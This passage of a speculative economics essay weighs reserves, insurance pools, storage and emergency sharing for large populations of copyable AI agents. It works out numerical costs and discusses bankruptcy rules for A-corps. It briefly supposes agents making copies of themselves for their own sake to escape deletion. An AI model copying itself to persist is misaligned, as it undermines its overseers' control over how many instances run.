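| Hosts store insolvent agents or run them very slowly | A deposit of 0.02 | More agents in storage, each with its own deposit |
| The owner keeps everyone running in an emergency | 90,000 a year during the slump | Uses up the surplus if new copies qualify |

The reserves would make copying slightly less profitable, so copying on the owned site would stop at about 967,000 agents instead of a million. The reserves would also sustain those agents through a year-long slump.

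But a reserve of money can't run a chip if nobody has electricity to sell. When the whole site is short of power, agents that spend their savings at the same time only bid up the price. The reserve has to include fuel, batteries or a contract with a supplier elsewhere. This would cost more than the lost interest, and thieves could steal the fuel or batteries.

Insurance is cheaper, because only some agents need it at any one time. If each agent has a 5% chance of having no work in any month, about 5,000 agents in a pool of 100,000 claim each month, and the other 95,000 can support them by each paying a premium of 5.3% of an agent's running cost. On average, agents get their premiums back in claims. But if one family added 1,000 copies that never worked, there would be about 6,000 claimants and the premium would rise to 6.3%. To prevent this, the pool could refuse to cover a copy until it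 had worked for some months. The pool should also include families with different skills, so that its members don't all lose their work at once, as the Alices did.

Storing an agent switched off would cost the least. It should cost even less than the slow retirement described earlier, which the deposit of 0.02 covers. Salib mentions that OpenAI planned to keep GPT-4 on a hard drive for future historians.

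Because a stored agent earns nothing, the rule gives companies that copy for profit little reason to make more copies. It could encourage agents that make copies for their own sake, since those copies would no longer face deletion, but the deposit would limit this. Getting agents out of storage is the expensive part. An agent might wait there forever unless a law required employers to restart suitable stored agents before making new copies. If a stored agent did 80% as much work as a new one, the employer would lose a fifth of that job's output.

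Storage could also serve as a bankruptcy rule for A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and "die", leaving the better-run ones in control of resources. A bailout would weaken this selection by leaving bad managers in charge. Storing the agents instead would take away their resources without destroying the agents themselves.

Emergency sharing is the closest rule to Hume's public granaries. In the slump on the owned site, the owner could keep every agent running by giving up only 90,000 a year of its rent.

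Copying could quickly use up this benefit if new copies also qualified. Somebody could make a copy that produced less than its running cost and have the owner pay the difference. This could continue until there were 1.96 million agents and no surplus left. The rule should therefore exclude copies made after the emergency began, or charge their makers for them.

The rule can reduce copying instead if it makes whoever profits from the copies pay for the emergency. Suppose one year in ten is a slump, and the owner has to keep every agent running through it. The last agent the owner hires must now earn enough, averaged over good years and bad, to cover its running cost. The owner would stop at about 941,000 agents, 6% fewer than before. If taxpayers elsewhere paid, the owner would have no such reason to limit copying.

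None of this helps much in the slump under open access, where there is no owner to charge and the agents' only option is to slow down together. Where the hardware has an owner, emergency sharing needs someone who can declare an emergency and make the owner obey. A government can do this to a company on its territory, perhaps using a published test such as average income falling below running cost for a month. It would have much less power over agents that own their machines and generate their own electricity.
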